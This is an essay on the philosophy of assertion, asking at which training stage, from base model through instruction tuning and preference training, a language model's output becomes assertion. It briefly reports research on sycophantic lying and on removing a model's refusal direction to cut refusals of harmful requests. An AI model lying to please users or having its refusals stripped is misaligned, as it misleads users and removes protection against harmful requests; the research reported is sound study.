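# When Does a Language Model Begin to Assert?

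## What counts as an assertion, and what are the steps from base model to chatbot?

An assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. Philosophers of language class it as a speech act, along with asking, promising and ordering, and have argued since the nineteenth century about what it takes to perform one. A large language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that developers have trained further, in several stages, to respond to users. A model continues text after its initial training, but by the end of the last stage it seems to tell people things. Whether its output becomes assertion along the way, and at which stage, depends on what assertion is and what each stage changes.

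### Content and force

A geography teacher tells her class, "Canberra is the capital of Australia". A pupil reads the same sentence aloud from a worksheet, and an actor playing a diplomat speaks it on stage. A base model, which is a language model that has been through only its first stage of training, prints it as the next line of a half-finished list of facts.

The words and their meaning are the same in all four cases. Philosophers call the shared meaning the content, and what a speaker does with it the force. The teacher asserts, the pupil recites and the actor pretends to assert. It is an open question whether the base model does anything of this kind and, if so, what.

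The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces the distinction to Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce. Frege argued for it using conditionals. Someone who says "If Canberra is the capital of Australia, Sydney isn't" asserts the whole conditional but leaves open whether Canberra is the capital, yet the words in the if-clause have their usual meaning. So force can't be part of the meaning of the words. Michael Dummett thought that force comes from a convention of using declarative sentences to assert and interrogative ones to ask. Donald Davidson objected that no conventional sign could guarantee force, because liars, jokers and actors would use the sign too. Even if English had a special word for "I am now asserting this", an actor could say it on stage without asserting anything.

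So we can't tell a sentence's force from its printed words alone, whether a person or a machine produced them. Leighton raises this problem in *Do LLMs Speak?* with a similar example. A user types a question and the model produces a sentence that names Paris as the capital of France, but it is unclear whether the model has said anything in doing so.

G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd as an assertion, although it may well be true. This gives us a test for assertion in human speakers. If the teacher adds "but I don't believe that" to her sentence, she seems to take back what she has just vouched for, whereas a pupil who adds it is making a reasonable comment on the worksheet. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, presented both kinds of case to 12 language models and asked whether the speaker made sense. The worksheet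 setting raised the models' acceptance of the odd sentence by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning switched on and 40 with it off, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary coherent sentence. Most of these models are therefore sensitive to force when they judge somebody else's words. This is weaker evidence about their own words than it looks, and the reasoning traces suggest that the models were partly recalling a textbook puzzle, since some of them mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces.

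### Four families of theory

Philosophers disagree about what the teacher does that the pupil doesn't. Most of their answers fall into four families. Each family sets a condition that the speaker must meet, and that condition is the important part for a language model.

One family of definitions is based on intention and belief. On a definition adapted from Paul Grice's work of 1957, the teacher asserts that Canberra is the capital if she intends her pupils to believe it, intends them to recognise that intention, and intends them to believe it at least partly because they recognise it. The last condition distinguishes telling the class from leaving an atlas open on the desk. The definition is demanding, since a speaker must have intentions about what other people recognise in her. It is probably too strict even for humans, because a witness who repeats her story with no hope of convincing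 anybody still asserts it. On the philosopher Bernard Williams's less demanding view, a sincere assertion expresses the speaker's belief, and an insincere speaker intends the hearer to think he holds the belief.

Even this lighter account requires a speaker with beliefs, and Bernard Williams himself applied that requirement to machines in 1973. He said that a machine makes assertions only in "an impoverished sense", because the concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not mirror what one believes (quoted in Iwan Williams and Bayne, 2024, *Chatting with Bots*).

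Timothy Williamson proposed instead that a single rule defines assertion: one must assert something only if one knows it. He compared assertion to games, where a move counts as a chess move because the rules of chess are in force. As evidence, he pointed out that "How do you know?" is a fair reply to almost any claim, and that it seems wrong to tell somebody flatly that her lottery ticket lost when one has only the odds to go on. Critics find the rule too strict. A man who reads the time off a clock that stopped days ago, and happens to be right, doesn't know the time, but he seems to do nothing wrong in saying it. In Jennifer Lackey's counterexample, a creationist teacher tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she sees that the evidence supports it, although she can't bring herself to believe it. Rival rules require only truth, or justification, or belief.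 Experiments on ordinary speakers' judgements currently lean towards justification, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unsettled.

For a language model, which of these rules is correct matters less than whether any of them applies to it. On accounts like Williamson's, a speaker asserts if the rule applies to her, even if she breaks it. Different philosophers have suggested that for a rule to apply, the speaker must understand it, deliberately accept it, or face penalties for breaking it. A system can behave as a rule requires without meeting any of these conditions. Zheng and colleagues asked models what a speaker could say given various combinations of evidence and belief, and the models answered according to the speaker's belief, even when her evidence pointed the other way. The models' answers fit a belief rule, but that doesn't show whether any rule applies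 to them when they produce their own text.

A third family of accounts treats assertion as taking on a commitment. For Peirce, someone who asserts a falsehood without a good excuse is liable to social penalties. Robert Brandom stressed that the speaker must defend her claim against legitimate challenges, and that her hearers may claim whatever follows from it. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, combines the two ideas. A speaker commits herself to a proposition when others may criticise her if it is false and she has to show that it is true if challenged. If someone says "I guess that Luca kissed Mara" and is asked "Is that true?", she can reply that she doesn't know. If she had said "Luca kissed Mara", she couldn't give that reply without withdrawing her claim.

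Commitment alone doesn't seem to be enough for assertion. Peter Pagin imagined a speaker who solemnly declares that she commits herself to the truth of the proposition that there are black swans. She has announced a commitment, but she hasn't quite said that there are black swans. Marsili also requires that the speaker take on the commitment by explicitly presenting the proposition as true, which would exclude such cases.

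In Brandom's commitment theory, commitments exist because members of a community treat one another as having them, so whether a speaker is committed depends partly on the hearers. If users hold a chatbot to its word, part of the condition for commitment may therefore already be met, however the chatbot was trained. But Schlangen (2025), who cites Brandom in a keynote talk, adds that there was no commitment if breaking it can have no consequences. This raises the question of what could count as a consequence for a chatbot, and so whether it has sanctionability, the capacity to suffer a loss when hearers withdraw their trust.

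The remaining family of accounts appeals to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts that pumped blood kept their owners alive, which is why hearts still exist. Graham, and separately Simion and Kelp, similarly hold that the function of assertion is to produce true beliefs in hearers. This condition concerns a history of selection and need not involve the speaker's state of mind when speaking. That makes it the easiest condition for a machine to meet, perhaps too easy. A thermometer has the function of matching its reading to the temperature, but hardly anybody thinks that thermometers assert. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, accordingly require that anything capable of assertion have outputs with a descriptive function, meaning the function of saying how things are, and that the agents it deals with be able to sanction it.

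### Lies, mistakes and lucky guesses

An account of assertion must include lies. If the teacher tells her class, out of mischief, that Australia's capital is Sydney, she has asserted it, which is why the pupils can blame her when they find out. She has also asserted it if she honestly confused Sydney with Canberra. If she says "Canberra" on a hazy memory and happens to be right, she has still made an assertion, though a careless one.

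All four families of accounts can accommodate the fact that liars make assertions. Bernard Williams's account includes a clause for insincere speakers. For Williamson, a liar breaks the rule of assertion, so the rule must apply to her. For Peirce, she takes on the liability that marks an act as an assertion. On a functional account, a false assertion still has a function that it fails to perform, like a failing heart.

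Because neither truth nor sincerity is the test for assertion, inventing a court case doesn't show that a chatbot can't assert. If anything, as Williams and Bayne point out, people who worry about such "hallucinations" presuppose that the output presents a falsehood as a fact. Accuracy doesn't show that a model can assert, either. If a base model completes "The capital of Australia is" correctly every time, that shows only that it is reliable on capitals.

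### The training pipeline

Developers build a chatbot in two broad phases, pretraining and post-training. Millière and Buckner, in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the first as training on a corpus of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, to reduce the loss

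$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

where $t_1$ to $t_n$ are the tokens of a document. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that the document actually contains.

Nothing in the formula refers to Australia, so the best prediction depends on the document. In an atlas, the model does best by predicting "Canberra", but in a novel with a fictional capital, or a marked test with a pupil's wrong answer, "Sydney" may do better. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes these systems as mathematical models of how tokens are distributed in human-written text. That is a fair description of the objective, but Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a system which learned by predicting tokens does nothing else, a mistake they call the "redescription fallacy". Learning to predict may have produced other abilities,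 and the later stages of training optimise for other things.

Recent pipelines add further training before post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for a rerun of the later stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the research institute AI2. The rerun's "mid-training" stage uses new data and essentially the same loss as pretraining.

The next step, logically, is the chat format, a text layout with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. The model continues the text at the assistant's turn. The format is not itself a training stage, and anyone can use it to prompt a base model.

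Instruction tuning, which developers usually call supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example requests paired with good responses. In the OLMo 2 rerun, the loss is the same as in pretraining but is computed only over the assistant's tokens. The model is no longer trained to predict the user's words, which gives the assistant's words a special status in the document. The good responses needn't come from people, so a model can learn to answer from examples that no human ever asserted. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which covers the making of Olmo 3, a later family of open models, reports that synthetic data took about 4.9 million GPU hours on one supercomputer, some of it for this stage.

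Preference training raises the probability of responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate model to predict the ratings and then reward the chatbot for responses that score well. The OLMo 2 rerun uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate ratings model and trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with an earlier copy of the model as the baseline. The objective has no separate term for truth, so it favours true responses only as far as the raters do.

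Truth rewards depend on whether an output is correct, supported by a source or suitably confident. The OLMo pipelines use one variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores each one, and the update makes the responses that beat their group's average more likely. A small penalty keeps the model near its earlier state. Judging by the names of the datasets in the OLMo 2 rerun, the checks cover only mathematics and instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. A response can meet a word limit and still be entirely false, and a mathematics checker does not test factual claims about, for example, Canberra. RLVR is therefore a truth reward for mathematics, but only loosely one for the other instructions.

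The order of these stages is customary but not fixed. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that starts directly from the base model. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the instruction-following and reasoning models in the main Olmo 3 pipeline branch off from a "shared base" that has already had a round of supervised tuning on reasoning examples. That shared base is therefore not a base model in the sense used here. Anyone who compares "the base model" with "the chatbot" should check which stages lie between the two. Open projects make this possible by publishing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular moments in its training. The OLMo 2 rerun began from a public checkpoint, at step 1,907,359 of pretraining.

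### Being able to assert, and asserting

Whether a system can assert at all is one question, and whether a given output is an assertion is another. The claim that Williams and Bayne examine contains both: chatbots are the kinds of things that can assert, and some of what they now produce is assertion. (Their own verdict is more qualified, and treats chatbots as capable of "proto-assertion", which has only some features of the full act or has them only in part.)

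A speaker who can assert doesn't do so with every sentence. A teacher who reads a pupil's wrong answer aloud to correct it isn't asserting that answer, and a chatbot capable of assertion would assert nothing about Australia by writing a story in which Sydney is the capital. A system that lacks the capacity to assert makes no assertions of its own, even when it produces a true sentence. Williams and Bayne give the example of ants that happen to spell one out in the sand. The system's output may still carry someone else's assertion. Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make assertions by proxy, much as a minister speaks through a press officer.

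Whether chatbots can assert is a separate question from which of their outputs are assertions, and the same evidence can bear differently on each. Williams and Bayne observe that chatbots appear to ask, warn, quote and pretend as well as assert, and that it is natural to describe these changes as changes of force. This is a good reason to think that if chatbots can assert, some of their outputs are assertions and others aren't. It is weaker evidence that they can assert at all, since an actor can also play a scene that contains a question, a warning and a claim without asserting anything.

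The distinction also limits what a trigger could be. Unlike training, a prompt does not change the model itself. So if a chat-formatted prompt were enough to make a base model assert something, the model must already have had the capacity to assert and lacked only an opportunity to use it. If that capacity requires belief, a function, or something to lose, no prompt can add it unless the model already has the basis for it.

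### Five candidate triggers

Assertion might begin with any of five things that set a chatbot apart from a base model: the chat format, instruction tuning, preference training, truth rewards or a persona. The persona is the character the model produces text as, with traits and a first-person voice. It has no fixed stage in the pipeline, because developers can describe it in a prompt, write it into the tuning examples or reward the model for keeping to it.

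Which candidate looks best depends on the theory of assertion. If assertion is speech with the function of conveying truths, the obvious candidate is training with truth rewards, which selects outputs for being correct and not merely for being likely or welcome. On commitment theories, preference training looks best, because that is when hearers' verdicts begin to affect the system (though a strict follower of Brandom might ignore training and ask only whether people hold the chatbot to its word). If assertion requires a norm in force, instruction tuning looks best, because its examples teach the model "the format and norms of conversation", as Millière and Buckner put it. The doubt about whether a model that fits a norm is also subject to it applies fully here.

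Theories that explain assertion through intention and belief require something that holds a belief from one answer to the next. A base model continues a flat-earth pamphlet as easily as an atlas, so the best candidate on these theories is a stable persona. Dummett's older idea that convention supplies force supports the view that assertion begins with the chat format. By convention, a declarative sentence in the place of an answer, right after a question, counts as a claim.

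## Can a chat-formatted prompt make a base model assert?

The chat format is the easiest of the five candidate triggers to apply, because anyone who can run a base model can type a chat-formatted prompt. If such a prompt is enough to make the model assert, then later training isn't what makes a chatbot an asserter, though it may make the chatbot's assertions more accurate or more polite.

### How a base model continues a transcript

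*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base version of Ministral 3, a small recent model, treating an instruction as text to complete. On its own, "What is the capital of Australia?" could be the first line of a pub quiz, so a second quiz question would be a good continuation.

To get an answer from a base model, a developer has to make an answer the likely continuation of the prompt. *Talking About Large Language Models* gives the example of a user, Alice, who asks which country is south of Rwanda. Questions followed directly by their answers may be rare in the training text, but plays and film scripts contain many exchanges with a speaker's name before each line. So the developer puts a hidden passage before Alice's question. The passage introduces a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent called BOT, and includes two sample exchanges in which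 BOT answers correctly. The software then adds Alice's question after the human's label, followed by BOT's label. A likely continuation is now that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

After BOT's answer, a transcript usually continues with another question from the human, and a base model will often write that too, so the software around the model has to cut the text off. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described a system that ended a response when the model produced the label for the human's turn. The user sees only BOT's answer, although the model was part-way through writing a dialogue between two speakers.

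Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the general idea as a formula. Let $c$ be the conversation so far, $u$ the next turn, and $z$ the state of the person speaking, including their beliefs, goals and emotions. Then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

This amounts to picking a speaker who fits the conversation so far, then writing what that speaker would say next. The more detailed the context, the fewer speakers fit it. We can extend $z$ to also cover the kind of document, such as an encyclopedia, a quiz or a comedy sketch.

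The formula describes human conversation, and a base model matches it only as far as its training succeeded. The formula also doesn't show that the network settles on a speaker before choosing words. When people say that a base model "infers" what document it is in, the safe reading is that its predictions shift as the context grows, as they would if it were making that inference.

### Assistants made by prompting alone

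In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic got language models to behave like assistants by prompting them with 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. It never refuses a dangerous request in them, yet the prompted models often steered away from harmful behaviour, which suggests that they had picked up the assistant's character as well as the dialogue format. In about 6,000 comparisons, contractors chatted with pairs of models and chose the more helpful and honest response. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse than the full set. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt because these would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format. They also reported that the prompted models made things up when people used them as general assistants.

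*In-Context Alignment* (2023) replaced the fixed prompt with examples chosen for each request. Its software searched 9,716 requests, each paired with a response from GPT-3.5-turbo (a model behind ChatGPT at the time), and placed the most relevant pairs before the user's request in the prompt for an untuned Llama 2. The base model was therefore continuing text that already included a chatbot's responses.

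*RIDE* (2025) found that the base version of Mistral 7B, given well-chosen examples in its prompt, outperformed the instruction-tuned version on three alignment datasets. A base model can therefore produce good assistant-like answers without further training, so an argument that a chat-formatted prompt can't make it assert has to rest on something other than the quality of its answers. Both versions of the model date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that prompting can match current tuning.

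### Where the extra truth comes from

An invented example shows how a prompt can make a base model more accurate. Suppose that the model treats every factual question as part of either an encyclopedic text or a joke. In encyclopedic text its answers are true 95% of the time, and in jokes 20% of the time. If the prompt leaves the two kinds of text equally likely, the share of true answers is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.575$$

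Now somebody adds a line saying that the answers come from a reference work, and encyclopedic text becomes 95% likely. The share rises to

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.9125$$

or about 91%. By Bayes' rule, this requires a line that is 19 times as likely to appear before encyclopedic text as before a joke, which isn't asking much of a line about reference works.

The share of true answers has gone up by about 34 percentage points, though the model has learned no new facts. Its encyclopedic answers are still true 95% of the time and its jokes 20%. The person who wrote the extra line changed only how likely the model is to give each kind of answer. A line that made jokes 95% likely would have brought the share down to about 24%. No line could have raised it above 95%, because a mixture of the two can't be true more often than the encyclopedic answers are. Askell and colleagues had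 a similar worry that real prompts might teach a model only to imitate "some interpolation of the training distribution".

The arithmetic alone can't show whether a speaker is responsible for any of this rise, because a person's remarks could follow the same pattern. A geography teacher might say true things 95% of the time in class and 20% of the time in the pub, where she is mostly joking. But she has a view about the capital of Australia in both places, and in class she stops saying things she thinks are false. In the invented example, the change in mixture explains the whole rise, without any decision about what to tell anyone. So a prompt that makes a base model more truthful isn't, by itself, evidence that the model has begun to tell people things.

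### The case for the prompt

A chat-formatted prompt clearly changes a sentence's place in an exchange. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" answers nobody when a base model prints it in the middle of a list, but after Alice's question it answers her, and she may plan a journey around it. This doesn't depend on the prompt making the model more accurate, since accuracy isn't the test of assertion.

This kind of exchange is relevant to commitment theories. Alice treats BOT as having given her an answer, which on Brandom's version already goes some way towards committing BOT. She can also challenge the answer. In transcripts, a speaker who is asked "Are you sure?" usually gives a reason or backs down, so a base model will tend to continue with one or the other. According to Williams and Bayne, we expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it, explain it, avoid blatantly contradicting it, and retract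 it if it proves unsupported. They find that advanced chatbots do all of this to an impressive extent. They had tuned chatbots in mind, and a base model may do it less steadily, but the difference looks like one of degree.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses why, if an airport employee makes an assertion by reading an announcement over a loudspeaker, a computer doesn't make one by producing the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the same thing and walk to the same gate in both cases. One response the paper considers is that the employee's beliefs and intentions may play no part in how passengers get knowledge from the message.

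I don't think Alice's reliance on BOT is enough to make its answer an assertion, because people rely on tide tables in the same way. The airport case is also persuasive largely because the airport decided where the flight would leave from and has to deal with the passengers if the announcement is wrong. Nobody decided that BOT would answer "Burundi". A commitment theorist can reply that Alice also holds BOT to its word. But she can't see the passage that set up BOT, and she might stop holding BOT to its word if she saw that a few lines of text had created it. If so, she has attributed a commitment to BOT by mistake, and most people would say that such a commitment needn't be real.

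### One model, any character

The main argument that a prompt can't make a base model assert is that the characters are interchangeable. If the developer replaces the knowledgeable agent in BOT's description with a confident fool, the same weights will produce wrong answers in the same assured tone. If the description is of a swindler, they will produce what a swindler would say. A novelist who writes lines for a flat-earther and an astronomer doesn't herself claim that the Earth is flat or that it is round, even though the astronomer's line is true. So when a base model's assistant gets Burundi right, its correct answer still isn't a claim by the model.

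Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, develop this view with the base model explicitly in mind. They describe a prompted model as playing whatever part the dialogue so far suggests, and deny that there is any "true authentic voice of the base LLM" behind the parts. They use a game of twenty questions to show that even the part isn't fixed. Asked to think of an object, a person would pick one and stick to it, whereas the model only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the object may change.

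The assistant's part has no special status in a base model either. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions at writing the next thing a *human* would say in online discussions, chats with AI systems and task-oriented dialogues. Real people's turns were about as predictable to the base models as the models' own output, but markedly less predictable to the tuned versions. The prompts differed as well as the training, since the base models got the plain transcript and the tuned ones got instructions to play the user. Kang and colleagues also note that the base models sometimes wander off the subject. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) likewise found that models trained to play the user did better overall when training started from a base model than from an instruction-tuned one.

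The blog post *You've never talked to a language model* (2023) compares chatting with a language model to playing chess. If you turn the board round halfway through a game, two human players will have to rethink their plans, but two chess engines will play on just as well. Similarly, a language model can predict either side of a conversation, and it produces only the AI's side because the software stops it there. Otherwise, the same model would go on to write the user's next line. So if the prompt makes BOT's line an assertion by the model, it is hard to see why the user's line isn't a question by the model.

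The argument is strongest against theories that require belief. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a dialogue agent of this kind can't assert a falsehood in good faith, because in a literal sense it has no beliefs to be sincere about. They give the example of a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup that names France as the current champions. It looks like an honest mistake, but on their account the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. (Anthropic, which credits their paper among others, has since described trained assistants as characters too.)

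The argument is weaker against commitment theories. A con man who tells two customers opposite stories asserts both, so the fact that a base model would contradict itself under another prompt doesn't by itself show that it asserts nothing under this one. However, the con man has a position of his own that both stories are meant to hide, which the base model seems to lack.

On functional theories, a prompt fails for a different reason. Butlin and Viebahn argue that the outputs of pretrained models without fine-tuning don't have a descriptive function, and may function merely to be statistically probable. A prompt doesn't change the history that gave the outputs that function. But if a company tried a hundred prompts and kept the one that gave the most accurate answers, the combination of model and prompt would have a history of selection for truth. The 2021 prompt had no such history, because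 two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc before they had built any of their tests. So I think chat format alone can't give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but the way somebody chose the prompt might.

### Spokesmen and teachers

People also make assertions while playing roles. A company spokesman says what the company wants said, and Lackey's creationist teacher asserts evolutionary theory in class without believing it. So playing a role doesn't rule out assertion, and the comparison with a novelist's characters can't settle by itself whether a prompted base model asserts.

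Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two kinds of spokesman. One reads out a prepared statement and only conveys somebody else's assertion. The other is free to interpret, and so makes his own assertions about what his employer thinks. A base model playing BOT isn't the first kind, because nobody prepared the sentence about Burundi for it to read out. It resembles the second more closely, since it produces new sentences to suit the question. But the second kind of spokesman counts as asserting because he understands his employer's position and journalists can hold him responsible for misrepresenting it. Calling BOT a spokesman doesn't show that the model meets either condition.

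The teacher example raises the same difficulty. The teacher existed before she took the job, and she bears the consequences of what she says in it. If she tells her class something false on Monday, her pupils may trust her less on Tuesday. A base model's weights don't change during a conversation, so what BOT says on Monday has no effect on what the model produces on Tuesday unless somebody copies Monday's transcript into Tuesday's prompt.

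Some of this is easy to fix within a single conversation. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model could write down its object in hidden notes at the start of twenty questions and then answer from the notes, which would give BOT a fixed object to answer about. But the notes are more text in the context, and different notes would commit the same model to a different object. The role reply therefore counts against the claim that a character's lines are never assertions, though it doesn't show that anyone in the base model has taken on the character.

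### If a prompt is enough

A theorist who thinks assertion depends almost entirely on the hearers could still accept that the prompt makes a base model assert. Whether a model asserts would then depend on the conversation, and no point in its training would be the point at which it begins to assert. The same model could assert in one conversation and only continue text in another at the same time. Deleting the hidden prompt would end the model's assertions, and so would asking it for a scene from a play.

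It would also be unclear what was doing the asserting. The weights are the same in every window, so the better candidate is the whole system of model, hidden passage and turn-taking software. *Talking About Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction about belief. It holds that we can at least sensibly ask whether a whole dialogue system has beliefs, but that ascribing them to the bare model is a category error. It still concludes that a system as simple as BOT has none. If BOT itself were the asserter, the asserter would again be a character in a story, which is how fictionalists already see chatbots.

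People switch assertion on and off whenever they start or stop joking, so it isn't absurd that a model could switch too. It is odd, though, that somebody else does the switching for the model. Training can also make the prompt's effect permanent. Askell and colleagues trained a copy of their model to give, without the long prompt, the same probabilities that the original gave with it. Contractors preferred the prompted model to the copy only about 53% of the time, so the two behaved much alike. Anyone who thinks the prompted model asserts should presumably think the copy does too. But if the prompt wasn't enough to produce assertion, it is hard to see how copying its effects into the weights could be. In that case, training doesn't produce assertion just by changing the weights.

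## Does instruction tuning turn continuations into answers?

Askell and colleagues trained a model to imitate a prompted assistant, and it behaved like one without the prompt. Instruction tuning achieves a similar result more directly by training a model on example requests and responses. If assertion begins at this stage, the examples must change something besides how often the model answers.

### One training pair

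Suppose that a training pair consists of the request "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "The capital of Australia is Canberra", followed by a marker that ends the assistant's turn. As in the OLMo 2 rerun, only the response counts towards the loss. For $k$ pairs, where $q_i$ is a request and $r_i$ its response, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use the average

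$$L(\theta) = -\frac{\log P_\theta(r_1 \mid q_1) + \cdots + \log P_\theta(r_k \mid q_k)}{k}$$

To see what training does with the Canberra pair, take a single position in the response. The network gives each possible next token $w$ a score $z_w$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_w$. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ at that position is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_w} = p_w - y_w$$

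where $y_w$ is 1 for the token that the response contains and 0 for every other token. Training adjusts the weights to push the demonstrated token's score up with a force of $1 - p_w$, and every other score down with a force of $p_w$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model treats the question as a line from a pub quiz. For the first word of the response, it gives 40% to "What", which would begin another question, and only 10% to "The", so the push towards "The" has a force of 0.9. After "The capital of Australia is", the model already gives "Canberra" 95%, so the push towards "Canberra" has a force of only 0.05. Training on this pair pushes 18 times as hard on starting to answer as on naming the city. Over thousands of pairs, the facts vary but a response always follows a request, so the push towards responding accumulates. The push towards the end marker accumulates in the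 same way, which teaches the model to stop before it writes the user's next line.

An exercise in The RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows this happening. A base version of OLMo 2 1B rambles at first, repeating the prompt and garbling the turn markers. After a few hundred training steps, it gives short answers and stops. The book also shows how two large models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then goes on to plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models clearly had the fact, but Tülu 3 had also been through later training stages, so instruction tuning can't account for the whole difference.

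### How little it takes

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, most of them from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Crowd workers compared the model's responses to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and rated them at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and later training teaches it which format to use with users.

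The training set also included 150 stories from a forum for fiction writers. The loss is computed the same way for a story as for a factual answer, since both are text to reproduce. A model can learn from the requests when to tell a story and when to give a fact, but the objective doesn't make one response a claim and the other make-believe.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model write responses, then checked how its base version ranked each token given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. The tokens that tuning changed most were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "cannot", while words that carried facts were mostly the base model's choice too. Lin and colleagues then gave base models a prompt with general instructions and three fixed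 examples, a method they called URIAL. AI judges gave the base version of Mistral 7B 4.63 out of 5 with this prompt, against 4.44 for the official tuned version. The base version of Llama 2 7B, using the same prompt, scored slightly below its tuned version.

The token figures probably understate the effect of tuning. The base model is given the tuned model's opening words, and once a text begins "Thank you for asking! The", an answer is a likely continuation for any model. The label "stylistic" also understates what some of the words do. "Cannot" may begin a refusal and "However" a qualification, so a few tokens can determine whether a response makes a claim at all.

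Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses alone, leaving the user's turn empty. An AI judge preferred the resulting model to a normally tuned one in 43.3% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. It preferred the base model to the normally tuned one in 2.4%. The base model already had much of the link between request and response. It gave a request's own response a higher probability than a response to a different request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the tuned model did.

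Even training on poems alone brought the win rate to 22.9%, and a model trained this way explained in ordinary prose how US states got their names. Finally, Hewitt and colleagues skipped training and combined the base model with three handwritten rules, which made ending the response gradually more likely, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words. That version won 24.4% of its comparisons.

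These results come from small or old models and don't show that all post-training is superficial. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 1,000 mathematics examples improved a model's mathematics far more than 1,000 LIMA-style examples did. *The RLHF Book* rejects the hypothesis outright, partly because reinforcement learning on mathematics can improve a base model's reasoning across many tests. But getting better at mathematics isn't the same as beginning to assert things, so this criticism does little to support the view that tuning triggers assertion.

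### Truth and confidence before and after

Tuning might change a model internally in ways its word choices don't reveal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, one with only instruction tuning, and one with full post-training. For each model, the paper subtracts the average internal activity on false statements from the average on true ones. The difference is a "truthfulness direction", which can help classify new statements as true or false.

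The base model's truth direction worked almost as well in the other versions as their own directions did. On statements about cities, it classified the instruction-tuned model's internal states with 85.3% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for that model's own direction. Adding it to the tuned model's internal states also switched the model's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively. The base model's refusal direction transferred poorly. Removing it from the fully trained model cut refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%, while removing that model's own refusal direction cut them to 1%.

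If assertion requires an internal difference between true and false statements, instruction tuning doesn't seem to create that difference. This is only modest evidence against tuning as the trigger, because Du and colleagues asked the models to label statements they were given. The directions also depend on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that asking whether a statement is correct can turn the direction for factual statements almost at right angles to the one found without a question. Du and colleagues used the same kind of prompt for every version, so the match they found between versions may not extend to a model's own answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) did find a change after post-training as a whole, with chat models representing sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) more separately from other falsehoods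 than base models do.

The model's confidence changes more. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models it tested, including very small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, and that post-training can make them less calibrated. Du and colleagues looked for the cause in "entropy neurons", which adjust how spread out a model's probabilities are, but post-training had hardly changed them.

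*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's. This extra confidence is different from the commitment a person makes by claiming something. She owes a defence of her claim, but the fact that she said it isn't extra evidence that it is true. A model could also show this bias just because it had learned that the assistant's turn in the training pairs nearly always contains the good response.

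### Answering without knowing

The gradient in the Canberra example would have worked the same way on a false response. If the response had been "Sydney" and the base model had given that word a probability of 3%, the gradient towards it would have been 0.97. The gradient is just as large when the response is true but the model has no information that supports it. So people often worry that tuning teaches models to state things they have no grounds for.

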